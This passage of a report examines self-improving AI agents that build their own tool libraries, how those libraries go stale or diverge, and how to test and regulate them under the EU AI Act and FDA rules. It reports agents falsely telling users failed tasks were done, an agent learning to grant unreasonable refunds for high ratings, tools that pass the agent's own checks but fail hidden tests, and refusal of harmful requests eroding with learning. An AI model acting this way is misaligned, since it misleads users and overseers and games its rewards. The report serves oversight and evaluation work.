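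Even with full documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49% of tasks, compared with 88% to 100% for agents without experience, depending on the kind of change. The agents with outdated experience rarely looked anything up, and in 347 of 348 failed runs they told the user the task was done. The problem appeared whether the agent kept its experience in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a skill. A stored function that fills in `attendees` would presumably make the same mistake on every call until someone changed it.

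Website changes also hurt agents that use stored procedures. Xu and colleagues cite tests in which agents with workflow memories lost 11 to 14 points when the interface changed but the tasks stayed the same. *SkillShift-Bench* found a similar drop for executable skills. The success rate of ASI, which turns successful sessions into functions, fell from 53.7% on the original sites to 41.8% on the changed ones. When the changes affected how actions on the site worked, it fell to 15.8%. Some of that drop may not come from stale skills, because the changed sites could be harder for any agent.

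### Keeping a frozen library current

In Xu and colleagues' tests, telling the agent that a service had changed barely helped. The agent did better when, after each request, it read back what the service had stored, but this more than doubled the number of model calls. Monitoring the tools can take fewer calls because it doesn't require a check at every step.

Amazon's system records the version, inputs and output of every tool call, and a separate agent reviews these records in batches. These reviews revealed that a data service had switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75 and the tool's output shifted without a crash. Such shifts are easier to see with fixed code than with newly generated code, which varies anyway and may adjust to the change without warning. When another field had a different data type in production than in testing, generated code had adjusted without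 warning, while the tool raised the same error every time.

The system fixes a tool by running the building process again. The new version replaces the old one only after it passes the test cases and a person reviews it. Going back to an earlier version requires a configuration change but no retraining.

Other work proposes similar upkeep for skills. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills published on GitHub, recommends repeating representative tasks before and after each change to see whether success, safety or cost gets worse. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) uses evidence from past executions to decide which steps to freeze as code, which to leave as written guidance and when to reconsider. It keeps the workflows in versioned notebooks, so a developer can see what changed.

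According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), SkillOps solved 79.5% of household tasks with library maintenance and 71.9% without it. The 7.6-point difference measures the benefit of repairing and tidying a library in general, not of adapting it to a changed environment.

Adapting skills to a known change is still difficult. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) gives agents a set of skills for a software project and the official code changes in a new release, then asks them to update the outdated skills. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents for the physical world, reports that the best of six agents scored 69.7% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken updates. In ordinary use, an agent may not know that anything has changed, because a stale skill doesn't always cause an error. In the simulated markets, where agents had to learn a new rule from experience,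 none of the methods adapted reliably either.

Each repair also reintroduces some of the randomness of building a library. If Amazon's tool for the node that passed in 19 of 30 builds had to be regenerated, a new attempt would have about a 37% chance of failing the tests. Regenerating only that tool limits the risk to one node, instead of all 44 in a full rebuild.

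## What divergence means for testing and approving self-improving systems

Amazon built its alarm tools in advance, tested them and deployed one frozen library. Other agents keep writing tools after release, so copies that start identical can end up with different tools. Variation between learning runs is a much bigger problem for testing these agents than for testing a frozen library.

### Frozen copies and learning copies

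When a developer freezes one library and copies it, every copy has the tools that the testers examined, so users aren't affected if another build might have been worse. Variation between builds still makes the work hard to reproduce, and the old test results don't apply to a library rebuilt with a different model. A developer who builds twenty libraries and releases the one with the highest score also needs to test that library again, because of the winner's bias that Hu and Tang found with prompts.

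If every copy of an agent keeps learning, the tested copy is only one sample from a distribution. Suppose a company gives 1,000 customers the same office agent with the same starting tools. A year later, the customers may have 1,000 different tool libraries, and the test before release covered none of them.

How much an agent has learned before a test also affects the result. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) followed a simulated customer-service agent through 100 rounds of conversation. The agent kept written records of its past actions and the ratings they received. After every ten rounds, the researchers checked its safety on ten requests. Its safety was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

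A test that ended at round 50 would have missed this. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening in each round, about 40% of copies will have experienced it by round 50 and 63% by round 100. The real chance is unknown, because the study describes only one such run.

### How many libraries to test

Suppose testers build n libraries independently and find no serious fault in any of them. If the building process produces a faulty library with probability f, the chance of n clean libraries is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

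f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean libraries | 95% upper bound on the fault rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three clean libraries aren't enough to rule out a process that produces a faulty library more than half the time. The true fault rate may be much lower, but showing that it is below 5% takes 59 clean libraries. Even at a fault rate of 1%, about ten of the company's 1,000 customers would have a faulty library.

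The calculation assumes that the test libraries and the libraries in use come from similar tasks and a similar amount of learning. It also assumes that testers notice every serious fault. If they notice only half of the faulty libraries, 59 clean results give an upper bound of about 10% instead of 5%.

A developer can avoid much of this sampling by collecting the tools that different copies propose, testing them centrally and sending the same new library to every customer. The agents still learn from use, but each release is a frozen library that testers can examine. This slows learning, and some customers may not want to share tools that contain details of their work.

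### Tools that work only on the task at hand

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *EvolveTool-Bench*, examined how well an agent's own checks detect faulty tools. Their benchmark tests libraries of executable Python functions. The first version, from April, had nine sessions of 11 tasks. The tasks involve invented file formats, a simulated web service and numerical calculations, so the agent can't rely on solutions from its training data. Each session has the same structure:

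| Role | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | Use the tools it starts with |
| Gap | 2 | Do something that its tools can't do yet |
| Variant | 2 | Solve a related problem, ideally with an existing tool |
| Compose | 1 | Combine several tools |
| Regress | 1 | Show that an earlier ability still works |
| Adversarial | 2 | Handle unusual inputs |

This structure makes it possible to measure the library separately from the overall task score:

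- Reuse is the share of suitable tasks on which the agent used an existing tool.
- Redundancy is the share of tool pairs that do the same job.
- Composition is the share of compose tasks that the agent passed.
- Regression is the share of regress tasks that it failed.

A "library health" score averages these four measures with the share of tools the agent used and the share that met a quality standard. Redundancy and regression count in reverse, so less of either raises the score. Safety has a separate score that makes up 15% of the benchmark's overall score, but the results table does not list it.

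With Claude Sonnet 4, all the systems completed between 63.6% and 68.2% of tasks. ARISE, which writes and tests tools, completed the fewest but had the best library health, at 51.7%. Library health was 41.4% for an agent that wrote no tools and 38.3% for one that wrote tools without testing them. These differences deserve some caution because Kaliyev also developed ARISE and the first version reports no significance tests.

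Averages like these can also hide a serious fault. The quality standard combines correctness, robustness, generality and code quality. One function for computing checksums, which detect damaged data, failed every hidden correctness test. It still scored 0.75 out of 1, above the required 0.5, because it was tidy and did not crash.

A revised version of the study drops the combined score and counts only tasks whose results a program can check. It covers eight sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and three seeds. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then ran each stored tool on 10 to 22 inputs that the agent had never seen. Of the 222 tools, 96.8% scored zero for correctness.

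The agents' own sessions gave little sign of this, because the check during a session covers only the answer to the current task. In a smaller test with a Sonnet model, one agent wrote a decoder for an invented binary format. The decoder passed half of the agent's own tests, and the session's task score was 95%, but the decoder failed every hidden test. It worked on data like the agent's own examples but didn't follow all of the format's rules.

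Human-written programs passed all the hidden tests, and one record-checking tool was fully correct with all three seeds, so the tests were possible to pass. But nearly every other tool scored zero with every seed, so agreement between the three runs would not have indicated quality. Guo and colleagues found the same with written skills, where separate chains of rewriting converged on worse versions.

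A stronger model or better tests might improve the results a lot. Amazon's tool-maker could check its work against past cases with known answers, and most of its tools passed the new test cases. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but an approval process should not rely on tests that the agent wrote.

### Why an unsafe tool may stay in the library

A tool can do its job correctly and still be unsafe. Shao and colleagues tested this for executable tools by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and gave the agent a chance to write a tool. The second was similar but contained a hidden danger, such as an archive with files set to unpack outside the chosen folder.

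Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, according to a model that judged the recordings. In 34.5% of the tasks, the tool was vulnerable. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check, so inspecting the library would have found nothing wrong. For example, one agent wrote a tool for finding personal details such as names and phone numbers in customer data. It later used the tool on medical data, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The main results don't include agents that wrote fresh code for the second task, so they can't show how much of the danger comes from keeping tools.

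Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that a dangerous tool will stay in the library permanently if it proves useful. (This is not the MUSE-Autoskill team.) They support this mostly by argument, along with a case study in which they attacked two open-source agent frameworks. Everything they planted in one of the frameworks persisted. This shows that a library can retain harmful material, but not that agents often create such tools on their own or that the tools stay because they are useful.

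The mechanism is plausible, though. Systems that prune their libraries by use, like Test-Time Tool Evolution, or by success rate, like SLIM, would keep a popular tool that unpacks archives without checking them. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues) finds that skill libraries get worse as they grow unless skills are retired based on their results. But retiring skills this way would not remove an unsafe tool that gets good results.

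Tools that an agent builds are not necessarily permanent, because a developer can delete them and a repair or merge can change them. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for known weaknesses, then having a model judge its safety again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting, but they have not tested this.

### What has to agree

Testers don't need the libraries from separate runs to match in every respect. Tool names matter only if other software or written instructions refer to them. Functional equivalence matters for reproducing a result or swapping one library for another, but two libraries can divide the work differently and both do it well. Most users only need the agent's success rate on their kind of task to stay within a promised range.

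Safety limits are stricter because they have to hold in every copy. Ordinary equivalence tests can miss differences in safety. For example, one run might write an archive tool that checks where each file will go, while another writes one that doesn't. The two tools look equivalent until someone tests them on a malicious archive.

A developer can enforce some limits outside the agent's tool library. If the operating system lets the agent write to only one folder, no tool it writes can place files anywhere else, so the limit is the same in every copy of the agent. Other limits, such as a requirement that medical records no longer identify patients, are hard to express as a fixed rule.

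The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is a poor substitute for such limits, because it can change as the agent learns. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent that refused 99.4% of harmful programming requests. After it had collected written strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, it refused only 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. Testers therefore need to repeat the safety tests after the agent has learned, even if its tasks were harmless.

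### The case for variety

Making every library the same also has disadvantages, because searching for better tools requires trying different ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier versions for this purpose. *EVOTOOL* (Yang, Han and colleagues) also includes diversity in the rule that selects among versions of an agent's tool-use policy.

Variety helps only if the system selects for the right qualities. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a system improved a coding agent's workflow by having it write three solutions and pick one. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. One reason was that the selection step tended to pick more detailed solutions, including harmful ones. If the three attempts were independent, all three would be refusals in 4.8% of cases (0.363³). A selection step that picked a refusal only when all three were refusals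 would therefore produce nearly the observed rate. But attempts by the same model are probably not independent, so other parts of the workflow may also have contributed.

Identical libraries also share their faults. Suppose 5% of libraries have a serious fault. If 1,000 customers receive copies of one untested library, there is a 5% chance that every copy is faulty and a 95% chance that none are. If each customer's agent builds its own library, almost certainly about 50 will be faulty. The average number of faulty libraries is the same in both cases, but a shared fault could stop every customer's work at once, while scattered faults are harder to find and repair.

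Agents with different libraries could also check one another's answers. Suppose three agents answer each question and the majority answer is used. If each agent is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong only 0.12% of the time. But if all three share half of their errors, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time, so voting removes only about half of the errors.

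Long before language models, software engineers tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification, then ran them all on a million inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs. That was far more than independent errors would produce, because students working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

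Tools written by one model may be even less independent. All 30 of Amazon's builds failed on the same node, and even different models left out many of the same things in the skills that Guo and colleagues studied. Using different models, specifications or test cases might produce more useful variety than repeating one build with new seeds.

Developers can generate many different candidate libraries and release one that passes independent tests, so that every deployed agent uses the same one. They could also keep a second, separately built library as a fallback, but they would then have to test both.

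### Rules for systems that change after approval

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, has to pass a conformity assessment, and a "substantial modification" requires a new one. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European policy research centre CERRE, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

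Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* of the Act describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A better page reader easily fits that description. A new tool for sending email may not, because it lets the agent do something it could not do before. CERRE lists added tools among the changes that can alter a system's risks, and it recommends that regulators publish examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial.

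A provider can't list every tool an agent will write, especially if each copy writes different ones. The provider might instead specify the kinds of tools the agent may create, the data and actions they may use, and the tests they must pass. It is unsettled whether regulators would accept this as determining the changes in advance. In CERRE's reading, changes must at least stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Repeated learning runs could provide evidence that they do, but Article 43(4) does not require a specific number.

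A change within the plan can still cause problems in another system. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system's risk scores determine how readily another raises an alarm. An approved update makes the scores more accurate, but the alarm system may become less reliable because its makers tested it with the old scores. An agent's new tool could similarly make any system that uses the tool's output less reliable.

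Article 15(4) requires providers to design learning systems to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. The customer-service agent's habit of giving refunds came from a loop of roughly this kind, as did the spread of the Haversine shortcut in the Salesforce study. It's less clear whether a bad shortcut would count as a "biased" output.

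Providers do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It did not change the wording of Articles 15 and 43(4), but it allows the European Commission to limit some requirements, including those in Article 15, for products that other EU laws already regulate just as strictly.

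Most systems already on the market when the requirements take effect will have to meet them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment does not specify whether a tool that an agent writes for itself could count as such a change.

The Commission also has to publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor their systems after release. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy suggest three warning signs that would suit a tool-building agent:

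- A tool does worse on hidden tests while the agent's task scores stay high.
- The agent reuses its tools more often, but a smaller share of those uses are correct.
- An ability that worked in an earlier release stops working.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

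In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Manufacturers should also explain whether the changes will happen automatically, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients.

A manufacturer that sends one tested library to every device could describe its process fairly easily, especially if it replaced individual tools the way Amazon does. If every device wrote its own tools, the protocol would have to catch faults in tools that nobody had seen. The FDA also expects a plan to contain specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and it would be hard to write a plan that specific for an agent allowed to write whatever tools it needs.
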